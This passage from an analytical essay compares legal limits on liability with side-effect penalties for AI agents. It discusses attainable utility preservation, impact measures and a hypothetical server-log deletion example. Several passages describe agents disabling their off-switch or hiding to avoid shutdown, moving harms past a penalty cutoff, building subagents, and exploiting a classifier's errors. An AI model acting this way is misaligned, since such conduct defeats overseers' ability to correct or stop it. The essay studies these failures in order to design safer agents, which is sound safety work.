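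A penalty based on expected loss is already proportional to the risk an action adds. If an action raises the probability of a leak by 0.004, it adds 0.4% of the loss to the penalty. A judge who can only award the whole loss or nothing has more reason to exclude such a small contribution.

Some legal scholars have proposed making people pay for the risks they create, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This would be the closest thing in tort law to a side-effect penalty. Ben-Shahar worries about the administrative cost, because people could sue more often and each would receive only a fraction of the possible loss. Even for ordinary lawsuits, estimates published between 1985 and 2000 put legal and administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A program can penalize an AI agent for a small risk without a trial, though forecasting remote effects still takes computation.

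### Shavell's model of the scope of liability

Unlimited liability might also be so heavy that people give up useful activities. Shavell (1980), in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability*, studied this with an economic model, which Ben-Shahar summarizes. Its simplest version assumes strict liability, under which injurers pay for harm no matter how careful they were. An injurer chooses the level of care that minimizes

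cost of care + expected liability

Shavell defined the scope of liability as the set of circumstances in which the injurer has to pay. To see what happens when a court narrows it, suppose a firm can choose among three levels of care. An ordinary accident causes a loss of 100, and an improbable one causes a loss of 1,000.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected loss from ordinary accidents | Expected loss from improbable accidents | Total | Total without improbable accidents |
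|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.010 × 1,000 = 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Basic | 4 | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 0.006 × 1,000 = 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Thorough | 7 | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 | 12 | 10 |

A firm that pays for every accident takes thorough care, at a total cost of 12. If the court excludes improbable accidents from liability, basic care becomes the firm's cheapest option at 8, but the total cost to everyone rises to 14. The firm also no longer bears the full cost of the activity, so it may do too much of it.

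Excluding improbable accidents does little harm if care doesn't affect them. Suppose their expected loss is 6 at every level of care. The totals are then 16, 14 and 16, and the firm takes basic care whether or not the court includes the improbable accidents. The speeding streetcar hit by a falling tree is an example, because speeding doesn't make a streetcar more likely to be under a tree when it falls. The exclusion also does little harm if precautions against other accidents already prevent the improbable ones, as with the pens in *Gorris*.

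Without care, the improbable accidents in the table happen at most 1% of the time but make up half of the expected loss, so a low probability alone is not enough reason to ignore them.

In this model, a scope that is too wide doesn't lead to excessive care, because extra care cannot reduce payments for harm that care doesn't affect. But it can be "crushing" for the activity. Suppose the activity is worth 10 to the firm, and the constant 6 comes from accidents that would have happened even if the firm had closed. Basic care and ordinary accidents cost 8, so the firm should stay open. If it must also pay the 6, its costs rise to 14 and it closes.

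A side-effect penalty already leaves out those accidents because it counts only differences from the baseline. In Shavell's model, then, an accurate baseline prevents crushing liability, and adding a causal limit could reduce care.

The result is less clear under negligence law. Suppose the legal standard is thorough care, and a firm that meets it spends 7 and owes nothing. If a firm that takes only basic care must pay for all its ordinary accidents, it spends 4 on care and 4 on liability, for a total of 8. It therefore prefers to meet the standard, even when the court excludes improbable accidents from liability.

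But courts hold a careless firm liable only for accidents that proper care would have prevented. In an example Ben-Shahar takes from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, a stadium owner builds a 9-foot fence where a 10-foot one is needed. The owner should pay only for balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet up. By this measure, basic care costs the firm 4 + (4 − 3) = 5, so the firm falls short of the standard. If the court includes improbable accidents, basic care costs 4 + 1 + (6 − 2) = 9 and the firm prefers to meet the standard.

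Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, disputes that Shavell's model describes what courts do. For example, courts apply strict liability to activities such as fumigation because care does little to make them safe. But he agrees that any limit on negligence liability leads to more negligence. In his view, courts accept this to avoid the collateral damage that liability itself causes.

Grady is mainly concerned with inadvertence. People who pay reasonable attention still make occasional mistakes, and courts usually cannot tell those mistakes from ones caused by paying too little. In one of his examples, a bottling company's employees checked recycled bottles by eye at several stages. After a bottle exploded in a server's hand, a court let the jury infer that someone had missed a defect. The company could avoid such claims by buying an inspection machine, even if the machine cost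 more and missed more defective bottles. Limits on liability weaken the incentive to make that switch.

An accurate penalty on expected loss would not create the same problem, because it penalizes the risk of an action rather than an isolated mistake. But the problem could return if the penalty is inaccurate. For example, if it overestimates the harm of deleting files and underestimates the harm of compressing them, the agent will compress files it should delete.

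### Measuring the agent's own abilities

All these arguments assume that someone can estimate harm to other people. Attainable utility preservation avoids that step by measuring changes in what the agent itself could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent a set of extra goals, called auxiliary goals, and defined

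penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

Here s is the current state, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent never has to pursue these goals. It maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the task reward and the scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale means that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten would not change the agent's behavior.

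The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that hides to avoid being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Counting gains also gives an agent a reason not to accumulate money or computing power beyond what its task requires.

The formula does not assign blame. In an online discussion of impact measures, one participant pointed out that people use complicated rules to decide who is accountable when, for example, a couple's child breaks a vase, and suggested that a robust measure might need similar complexity. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a "red herring" in impact measurement. He treats impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, and uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for people's.

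The original experiments used five small gridworlds. In three of them, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. In another, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. In the last, it had to reach its goal without blocking a pallet that was moving toward a person. The researchers gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect, but the agents never saw the subtraction. The 30 auxiliary goals were random, and nobody had told the agents what counted as a side effect.

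Agents that learned by trial and error handled every layout except the off-switch, and in the crate layout as few as five random goals were enough. They failed in the off-switch layout because the switch's effect was delayed. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 on this goal. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch then. The penalty is the difference, 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Turner and colleagues proposed inaction rollouts, which they ran up to a fixed step, so their method contains a time limit but no rule about responsibility.

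In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the penalty in SafeLife, an environment where cells grow and die. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, agents completed their tasks while avoiding many side effects. These were small agents trained for one environment, so the results provide little evidence about language models that operate real software.

### Harms that leave the agent's abilities intact

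More recent work has mostly adapted the idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the value of acting and of doing nothing, and is penalized only when acting makes things worse. This penalty fits the ordinary meaning of harm better, but it removes the feature Turner and colleagues added to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown.

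*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the options attainable utility preservation protects are the agent's own. It proposes instead to constrain harm to the recipient first and let the agent pursue its objective within that constraint.

The distinction matters for harms such as those in *HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. The benchmark does not test attainable utility preservation, but that penalty could miss these deaths. If an animal's death doesn't change how well the agent could pursue any auxiliary goal, it adds nothing to the penalty.

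An auxiliary goal can capture a harm only if the harm changes something the goal depends on. A defender could point to the gridworld with the person, where touching the person removed them from the grid and agents with random goals learned to avoid this. That worked because the person was part of the state on which those goals were based.

Invented figures for the server example show the same pattern. Suppose the designer chooses three auxiliary goals and scores the agent's ability to pursue each one.

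| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete the logs | Copy the logs elsewhere, then delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store new files | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Diagnose faults | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Keep the booking system running | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Total change divided by the scale of 21 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The penalty favors copying the logs first, as most operators would want, without needing an estimate of what the clinic would lose. However, 4 of the 11 points for deletion come from free space, which is the purpose of the task. The leaked patient record adds no points because the leak doesn't affect the agent's ability to store files, diagnose faults or run the booking system.

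The designer could add a goal about privacy, but would then be writing a list of harms. If the penalty instead used random goals that depended on every detail of the world, it would cover the leak without a list, but it would also cover every other change the agent caused, however trivial.

Naiff and Goel point out that a very capable agent has so many possible actions that it could change the world drastically and still keep its ability to achieve each goal. They also note that an agent can get around a limit on gaining abilities itself by building a subagent, but can't get around a limit on losing them that way.

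### When every action is costly

The main argument for a causal limit is that, in chaotic environments, penalizing every difference an agent makes leaves it either idle or barely restrained. Suppose the agent can do nothing, take a careful route to its goal, or take a destructive shortcut.

| Option | Task reward | Penalty on every difference | Penalty on predictable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
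| Careful route | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| Destructive shortcut | 10 | 100 | 20 |

When the penalty covers every difference and λ is 0.2, the careful route scores 8 − 20 = −12 and the shortcut scores −10, so the agent does nothing. At λ = 0.05 the scores are 3 and 5, so the agent takes the shortcut, a problem Arbital calls "chaotic permissiveness". No value of λ makes the agent take the careful route, because both routes have the same penalty and the shortcut earns more. If the penalty covers only predictable harm and λ is 0.2, the careful route scores 8 and the shortcut 6, so the agent takes the careful route.

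Lindner and colleagues add that sensitivity matters most when ordinary actions trigger it. A heavy penalty would stop a robot from doing any job if every movement changed the world chaotically, but it would interfere little with normal work if only firing a weapon did so.

They also question the usual advice to start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the useful range is narrow, one reduction can turn an idle agent into a dangerous one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves that under a generalized version of the attainable utility penalty, the agent always takes the baseline action when the penalty's weight is above some threshold.

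Side-effect penalties have also produced idle agents in experiments. Wainwright and Eckersley trained SafeLife agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Agents with larger penalties tended toward inaction and never completed their goals. In levels where the only task was to find the exit, even mild penalties almost completely prevented agents from finding it and did not improve their safety scores. This was partly because the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, so random cell growth kept adding to it whatever the agent did.

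Turner and colleagues found a different cause. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale, and the final reward was 1 − λ. For any λ above 1, the agent never finished.

Narrow penalties can work without making agents passive. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents on system administration and customer service tasks, with a penalty for breaking specific rules, such as a requirement to read a file before changing it. Agents rewarded only for results broke the rules in nearly every run. With the penalty, violations fell to almost zero, task success remained high, and agents took about as many actions as before. The researchers repeated the training only three times, and it is much easier to check whether an agent read a file first than whether it harmed a clinic.

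An opponent of causal limits can answer that the inaction problem affects penalties on change, not penalties on expected harm. Averaging over what the agent does not know removes chaotic effects without a cutoff, as with the missed vote in the server example.

This answer holds only while the agent's forecasts are vague. Suppose an agent could predict that driving a truck across town would alter traffic for years, causing 300 crashes and preventing 300 others. If the penalty counts only increases in harm, the agent is penalized for 300 crashes and doesn't make the trip. If reductions cancel increases, the penalty is zero, but the agent could then also justify causing a crash by predicting that it would prevent two others. Many people would reject that trade, and a designer who agrees with them needs some way to decide which crashes the agent should be held responsible for.

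### Environmental review

US environmental law is a better comparison than tort law here because, like a side-effect penalty, it looks forward. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. If the effects may be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. Since nobody pays damages under the Act, crushing liability cannot explain why the Supreme Court has limited which effects agencies must study.

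The first of three main cases followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which damaged one reactor while the other was shut down for refueling. When the operator wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a group of local residents argued that regulators had to consider the psychological harm that fear of another accident would cause people nearby, and an appeals court agreed.

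In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Rehnquist accepted that the residents' fears could be real and damage their health. But he held that the statute covers an effect only if a physical change to the environment is a fairly close cause of it, and compared this requirement to proximate cause in tort law. The fear came from a risk of an accident, and a risk is not a change in the physical environment.

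Rehnquist also gave a practical reason. Agencies have limited time and money, and he thought that having to develop psychiatric expertise they didn't otherwise need could distract them from the effects Congress cared about most. An AI agent also has limited computing time, so forecasting every remote consequence may make its forecasts of the important ones worse.

*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned Mexican trucks. Since 1982, a moratorium had kept most of them out of the US interior, and President George W. Bush planned to lift it. Congress refused to let the trucking safety agency process applications from Mexican carriers until it issued new safety rules. The agency issued the rules without studying the pollution that the additional trucks would cause.

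The trucks could not enter without the rules, so the rules were arguably a but-for cause of the pollution. The Court unanimously held that but-for causation was not enough. The president controlled the moratorium, and the agency had to register any carrier willing and able to meet the legal requirements. Justice Thomas reasoned that an agency with no power to prevent an effect is not its legally relevant cause, and that a study would serve no purpose if the agency could not act on the results.

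This reason applies well to an agent choosing among actions. If an effect follows equally from every option, including doing nothing, it adds the same amount to each score and cannot change the choice, so leaving it out saves computation. *Public Citizen* went slightly further, because the agency could have kept the trucks out by never issuing the rules, but the Court treated the agency as having no authority to do that for environmental reasons. A designer who copied the rule would need to specify which options the agent may legitimately take, and an agent could use a narrow specification to avoid penalties for effects it could have prevented.

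The third case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned a proposed 88-mile railroad from Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board approved it after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and environmental groups sued, and an appeals court held that the Board should have said more about the effects of additional oil drilling upstream in the basin and of refining the oil downstream, for example on the Gulf Coast.

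All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts should defer heavily to an agency's choice of how far its review should reach. He also held that the Board did not have to study even the foreseeable effects of separate projects, because other people would decide whether to drill and refine, and the Board regulated neither activity. He complained that ever longer reviews had delayed construction and discouraged people from proposing projects, which is a human version of the inaction problem.

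Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result on the narrower ground of *Public Citizen*. In her view, the Board had no legal authority to reject a railroad over harm done by the products it would carry, so it had no reason to study that harm.

Kavanaugh's limit depends on whether a separate project comes between the original project and the effect, not on distance. He wrote that an agency may still have to consider a project's own effects when they occur later or elsewhere, such as runoff that harms fish many miles down a river. The limit therefore resembles the free-act principle more than a time limit.

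It also excludes an effect close to the railroad's purpose, which was mainly to carry oil. Leaving out the drilling is easier to defend if whoever approves the wells will study it. Likewise, if one AI agent prepares a file and a second sends it, the first can ignore the effects of sending it only if something else checks the second. When many agents have the same limit, each can leave the harm for another to count, and none of them counts it.

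### Moving harm past a fixed boundary

Agencies have sometimes divided a large project into parts that each seem too small to need a full review. Courts call this segmentation and can require a single review of the whole. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan has a similar incentive whenever its penalty stops at a fixed boundary, and it may be much better than an agency at exploiting that boundary.

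Suppose an agent compares n harmful plans that are equally good for its task. For each plan, there is an independent probability q that the harm falls outside the limit. The chance that at least one plan escapes the penalty is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a limit misses each harmful plan independently with probability q = 0.1, the chance that it misses at least one is 10% for one plan, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. A limit that misses only a tenth of harmful plans can therefore miss nearly all the plans that a capable agent chooses. Shavell's conditions treat the probability of the excluded accidents as fixed, so they don't protect against an agent that can select plans that make those accidents more likely.

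One reply is that, even without the limit, an agent would still have an incentive to get around the penalty. A capable agent could exploit errors in the estimates of harm, build a subagent or find large changes that leave its own abilities intact. Naiff and Goel leave open whether any impact measure would hold up against a sufficiently capable agent. This reply is fair, but a sharp cutoff is still a problem because an agent can exploit it even when every forecast is correct. An agent can exploit an unlimited penalty on expected loss only if the forecasts contain an error.

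Designers can also choose a boundary that is hard to move a harm across. An agent can often delay the loss of a record by a day with almost no effort, but it is harder to turn that loss into a different kind of harm. A risk list is therefore harder to evade than a time limit, provided that the list describes the harm broadly enough. The agent also gains nothing from the harm itself, so it will move a harm past the boundary only if the reward it gives up by doing so is smaller than the penalty it avoids.

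A third possibility is to hide the boundary or choose it at random. Courts do something like this unintentionally, because nobody knows in advance exactly how far a judge will extend liability. But with a random time limit, the agent still gains by delaying harm. If there is a 90% chance each day that harms keep counting, a harm after k days counts with probability 0.9ᵏ. On average, this is the same as discounting harm by a factor of 0.9 per day.

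Tort law addresses this more directly by relaxing the limit for people who cause harm on purpose. Grady quotes section 33 of the Restatement (Third), which makes people who cause harm intentionally or recklessly liable for a broader range of harms than those who are merely negligent. He thinks the difference makes sense because people can easily avoid deliberate wrongdoing but can't avoid every lapse.

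A designer could adopt the same rule for the server agent. With a seven-day cutoff, the penalty for deleting the logs is 10.8. If the agent first makes a temporary copy that expires after one day, every later harm is delayed by a day, so the booking failure moves to day 8 and the penalty falls to 2.8. Under a rule like section 33, evidence that the agent made the copy to get past the cutoff would remove the cutoff and restore the full 14.8. The designer would need to know why the agent made the copy, since a careful agent might make the same copy to give engineers an extra day to object.

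## Whether a limit can be drawn without value judgments

Under a rule like section 33, the designer of the server agent has to judge whether the agent had a bad reason for delaying a harm. A seven-day cutoff doesn't seem to require this judgment, because a program can apply it with a clock. If every limit worked that way, designers could avoid the disputes about right and wrong that make tort cases hard to decide.

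Value judgments can enter when people state a limit, apply it to a case, or choose it over another limit. For example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour contains no value terms, and a radar gun can apply it, but people chose 70 over 50 by weighing lives against travel time. The table covers the first two stages, stating and applying, for four of the limits on the server agent.

| Limit | Stated without value terms? | Applied without value judgments? |
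|---|---|---|
| Seven-day cutoff | Yes | Yes, once someone has fixed the baseline |
| Probability threshold | Yes | Only once someone has chosen how to describe the events |
| Stop at a free, deliberate and informed act | Disputed | Rarely in hard cases, such as pressure from a manager |
| Risks that made the conduct wrongful | No | Only if someone has listed the risks beforehand |

The third row is disputed because people often call a threat coercive only if they think making it was wrong. Choosing among the rows always seems to require a value judgment, though some legal theorists believe facts about causation can settle where liability should end.

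### Proximate cause as policy

A few days before Christmas 1924, New York shopkeeper William Markowitz sold an air rifle to 13-year-old Richard Kevans, although state law prohibited sales to anyone under 16. Richard's mother told him to return it, but Markowitz refused to take it back, so she hid it. Six months later, Richard found the rifle. He and a friend shot at a paper target over a hole in a cellar door, and a shot went through and blinded seven-year-old Charles Henningsen in one eye.

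In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), the court awarded $23,000 against the shopkeeper. It used a test from Joseph Beale, a Harvard law professor, under which liability ends once the danger the defendant created has reached "a position of apparent safety." The court held that the danger had not reached such a position, even though a parent had hidden the rifle. Beale had applied his own test differently. He wrote that if an explosive reaches an adult, its supplier is not the proximate cause of anything a child later does with it.

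In *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), Knobe and Shapiro use the case to introduce the legal realists, who explained rulings more by judges' sense of justice and good policy than by legal rules. Leon Green, the realist who noticed the mismatch with Beale, argued that courts seem to ask about causes but really ask whether the defendant should be held responsible. William Prosser and Page Keeton suggested in their treatise that "responsible cause" would be a better name than "proximate cause". On this view, a judge first decides who should pay and then calls that person's act the proximate cause. Judge Andrews had said much the same in his *Palsgraf* dissent.

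The realists' best evidence is that the result can depend on how wrongly someone acted, even when the physical events hardly differ. In some older cases, a town left a dangerous excavation open and someone fell in. Courts held the town liable if another person had carelessly forced the victim in, but not if the push was deliberate.

The American Law Institute has largely accepted the realist view. Its Restatement (Third) kept the term "proximate cause" only in parentheses. Abrams reports that the Institute "fervently hopes" the next Restatement will not need the parenthetical.

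Knobe and Shapiro object that judges often find proximate cause even when the defendant owes nothing. In many states, immediate family members cannot sue each other for negligence. If a drunk husband runs over his wife in one of these states, he owes her nothing, but no judge would deny that his driving was the proximate cause of her injuries. A realist can answer that judges use proximate cause only when they have no plainer reason for a result, and that family immunity is a plain reason. Knobe and Shapiro doubt this, because judges could use the doctrine of duty for the same purpose. Their reply is not decisive, because courts evidently can have two flexible doctrines at once. In *Palsgraf*, Cardozo used duty and Andrews used proximate cause on the same facts.

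### Proximate cause as a fact

Causal theorists such as Beale and Moore think proximate cause is a real relation between events, which judges can get right or wrong. Moore's main argument is that people blame a careless driver who kills someone more than an equally careless driver who hits nobody, so causing harm seems to affect how much blame a person deserves. Causing harm could not have this effect if "she caused it" only meant "she should answer for it."

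Moore regards decisions like those in the excavation cases as mistakes. A push moves the victim no further when the person pushing means harm, and he thinks courts that treat an intended push as a stronger cause are counting guilt twice. But even if causation weakens along a chain, as he argues, courts would still have to choose how weak a cause must be before liability ends.

Abrams defends a smaller factual claim, using a 2015 crash in Georgia. Christal McGee was driving at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed on photos and videos when she hit Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. Maynard sued Snapchat over the feature. A trial court dismissed the claim, partly because it found that McGee's reckless driving had broken the causal chain. In 2022 the state's supreme court revived the claim and asked whether a prudent manufacturer would have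 foreseen an appreciable risk of harm.

In Abrams's view, McGee's driving was objectively closer to the injury than the app, because the app could affect Maynard only through her driving. This ordering requires no opinion about fault, but it exists only along a single causal path. If one shop sells matches to an arsonist and another sells gasoline to his accomplice, neither sale is closer to the fire.

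The ordering also doesn't determine where a court should stop as it traces back from the injury. Abrams adds "principles of absorption" to determine who can bear the whole responsibility. Someone who intended the harm can, so the search ends there. Someone who caused it without fault bears no responsibility, so the search continues to whoever came before. A careless person may bear only part of it. Abrams calls these principles normative. A program could therefore work out the order of causes from a causal graph, but it would need judgments about fault to determine where to stop.

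The case for stopping at the nearest wrongdoer also depends on compensation. Abrams points out that a victim can recover a loss only once, so each additional defendant either reduces what the others owe or overcompensates the victim. If A sells B a gun and has to pay for what B does with it, A should be able to recover the money from B, but B has no such claim against A. This argument does not work for a side-effect penalty. Nobody receives the points a program subtracts, so designers can penalize two agents for the full loss from the same leak without overcompensating anyone.

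### How people select causes

The realists assumed that when ordinary people call something a cause, they are guided, like judges, by policy or a wish to justify blame. Causal theorists such as Moore assumed that people's idea of causation is independent of morality. Knobe and Shapiro think experiments have shown that both assumptions are wrong. Their claim concerns selection, the step at which people pick out a few contributing events as "the causes" and ignore others, such as the oxygen in the air. They do not deny that facts determine which events contributed to a harm.

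In a study by Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. One Monday an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. She would have had one if either of them had not taken a pen. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

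This might only show that people want to blame the professor, so another experiment used a harmless result. Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends while her husband Bill, without telling her, either buys or steals the right half from a friend. Participants saw Sue as less of a cause of the couple's owning the pair when Bill stole his half. Nobody needs to be blamed for owning bookends, so Knobe and Shapiro conclude that the broken rule itself changes how people see the causes.

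A third experiment produced the opposite effect. A boss tells Suzy to be in a room at 9 a.m. and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at 9 and set off a motion detector, which either would have triggered alone. Participants rated Billy as less of a cause when he broke the rule than when he was allowed to come. Wanting to blame him would have led them to rate him as more of a cause.

Knobe and Shapiro explain the results in terms of normality, which combines what usually happens with what ought to happen. When researchers asked people how much television it is normal to watch in a day, the answers fell between what people guessed was average and what they considered ideal. Answers about exercise, lying and cheating on exams followed a similar pattern.

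Thomas Icard and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. In simplified form:

causal strength = (1 − p) × N + p × S

Here p is the chance that people thinking about the case imagine the event happening, which is higher for normal events. N is 1 if the result would not have occurred without the event, and 0 otherwise. S is the chance that the event would have been enough for the result if other things had been slightly different. Suppose p is 0.8 for permitted acts and 0.2 for forbidden ones. In the pens case, N is 1 and S is the other person's p. In the motion detector case, N is 0 and S is 1.

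| Case | Professor or Billy | Assistant or Suzy |
|---|---|---|
| Pens, both have permission | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Pens, professor breaks the rule | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Motion detector, both have permission | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Motion detector, Billy breaks the rule | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The formula reproduces the direction of all the effects. If we treat both the deletion and the skipped identity check as necessary for the leak in the server example, the formula also predicts that people would rate the agent at 0.36 if it had permission to delete the logs and 0.84 if it didn't.

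Knobe and Shapiro then compare the theory with cases in Prosser and Keeton's treatise, which they chose because its authors were realists. In one case, a driver injured a pedestrian and a doctor treated the fracture with ordinary carelessness, which did not end the driver's liability. In another, a surgeon confused two hernia patients and operated on the wrong side, and the court held that this ended the liability of the railroad that had caused the hernia. Several courts have also excused a person who carelessly started one of two fires when the other had a natural cause. That result makes little sense if judges only want wrongdoers to pay, but it matches the motion detector experiment.

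The legal evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence. Knobe and Shapiro judge which act was more abnormal after they know who won, and in close cases the judgment could go either way. They say that in *Henningsen*, the mother's hiding of the rifle was about as normal as the illegal sale. Other courts have excused sellers on similar facts, and Knobe and Shapiro suggest that the parents in those cases behaved worse. They also treat the fire rule in *Ryan* as an exception that the court openly based on policy. Some psychologists still attribute the experimental results to participants' wish to blame someone, or to their guesses about what the people in the stories knew.

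If the theory is right, people first decide whether an act broke a norm, then whether it was a cause, and then whether the actor should be liable, so the value judgment comes earlier than the realists thought. A designer who copied this process would have to specify which acts are normal but would not have to settle who should be liable. That is a smaller task, similar to writing a list of permitted changes.

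### Learning the limit from cases

Grady argues in *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) that courts' decisions are much more regular than their explanations. He compares two collisions. In *Sinram* (1932), a tug carelessly hit a barge. The man in charge of the barge knew about the collision but loaded coal without checking for damage, and the barge sank. The tug's owner did not have to pay for the coal. In *The City of Lincoln* (1889), a steamer carelessly hit a sailing ship, which lost its compass and the log it used to measure distance. Its crew tried to reach the Thames, mistook one lightship for another and ran aground. The steamer's owners had to pay for the ship.

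Judge Learned Hand explained the result in *Sinram* by pointing to the low probability that someone would load a damaged barge without looking. Grady doubts that this was less likely than the loss of the navigation equipment in *The City of Lincoln*. He thinks the cases differ because only *Sinram* involved a second person who behaved wrongly.

He sorts the cases into ten patterns, five about later wrongdoers and five about the connection between the careless act and the harm. One pattern covers people who tempt others whom lawsuits do not deter, such as children, criminals and anonymous crowds. In one such case, a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disk jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, and the station was liable for that driver's death. Another pattern rules out liability for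 coincidences. When water from an open hydrant threw a child against a passing car, the driver's alleged speeding was not grounds for liability, because the same accident could have happened at any speed.

Grady says that anyone who sorts cases this way can reliably predict the results. He supports this with a large set of decided cases, but explaining those is a weaker test than predicting new ones. He also admits that some cases fall between patterns. In *Bigbee* (1983), a drunk driver crashed into a telephone booth, and the man inside could not escape because the door had jammed. California's highest court let him sue the telephone company. Grady thinks the decision was reasonable but concedes that blaming only the driver may be even more reasonable.

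A regular pattern in liability rulings might let a developer set a limit without stating it. The developer could train a program on thousands of accidents, labeled by whether the defendant had to pay, and use its predictions to decide which harms count in a penalty. Naiff and Goel suggest a similar method for impact in general, in which people rate how much difference various outcomes make and a separate classifier learns from the ratings. They warn that an agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

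Such a program could apply the limit without a written statement of values, but the values would still be in its training data. Grady's patterns depend on whether a second person behaved wrongly, so the accident descriptions would have to show this. Either someone would label the wrongdoing, or the program would learn to recognize it from human decisions. The developer would also have to choose the training cases. New York's fire cases would teach a different limit from New Jersey's, and Grady reports that one of his patterns has changed over time from no liability to liability.

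The labels would also reflect concerns that apply only to courts. Grady explains *Ryan* partly by the cost of insuring against large fires. A program trained on *Ryan* would learn to ignore the second house, even though a side-effect penalty doesn't involve insurance.

### Toxic waste and planetary orbits

Measuring physical change isn't enough to set a value-free limit on side effects, although it makes a penalty seem more promising than tort law for this purpose. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on the mass of a chemical plant's waste favors releasing a little poison over a lot of oxygen, because it ignores how harmful the waste is. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, since the plant shuts down if λ is high and may release poison if it is lower. The same penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, since that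 is a change too.

Replacing mass with toxicity as the physical measure of side effects would still require a value judgment. Chemists can define toxicity by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, and a program could then apply that measure without value judgments. But someone has to choose toxicity over mass, and they can't use chemistry to show that deaths matter more than kilograms.

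The problem remains even with larger, more familiar objects. Naiff and Goel cite Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates its actions have put the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Planets are as natural a category as any in physics, but the measure still fails because people care far more about human lives than about Jupiter's exact position.

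Penalties based on the agent's abilities avoid measuring mass, but they still need weights. Krakovna and colleagues wrote relative reachability and attainable utility as versions of one formula, which they called a value-difference measure:

d = sum over x of wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual))

Each x is something the agent might be able to achieve, such as reaching a certain state. Vₓ is how well the agent could achieve it, wₓ is its weight, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. By default all the weights are equal.

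The effect of equal weights depends on how the designer describes the world, so they are not neutral. Suppose a room contains a vase and a patient's ventilator, each of which can be whole or broken. As in the room with two vases, breaking either object leaves two of four states within reach, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Now suppose the designer also records which of four shelves a whole vase is on. The vase then has five conditions, and the room has ten states. Breaking the vase leaves two of them within reach, a penalty of 0.8, while breaking the ventilator leaves five, a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the vase now carries the larger penalty only because the designer described the vase in more detail.

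Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value reaching some states much more than others and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues agree that the formula can include such values, but they consider specifying them an open problem.

The choice of f also involves values. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a small world with an off-switch, measuring side effects against a baseline of inaction from the start. Agents penalized only for lost abilities disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. But counting gains can stop an agent from making changes that people would welcome, so a designer has to decide which mistake is worse.

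### Four choices in the server example

The figures for the server agent involve the same kinds of choice before anyone adds a causal limit, starting with which effects to list. Deleting the logs also warms the disk slightly and changes where the server writes thousands of later files. The table of losses leaves out these effects but includes a leaked record, because people care about privacy and not about where files sit on a disk.

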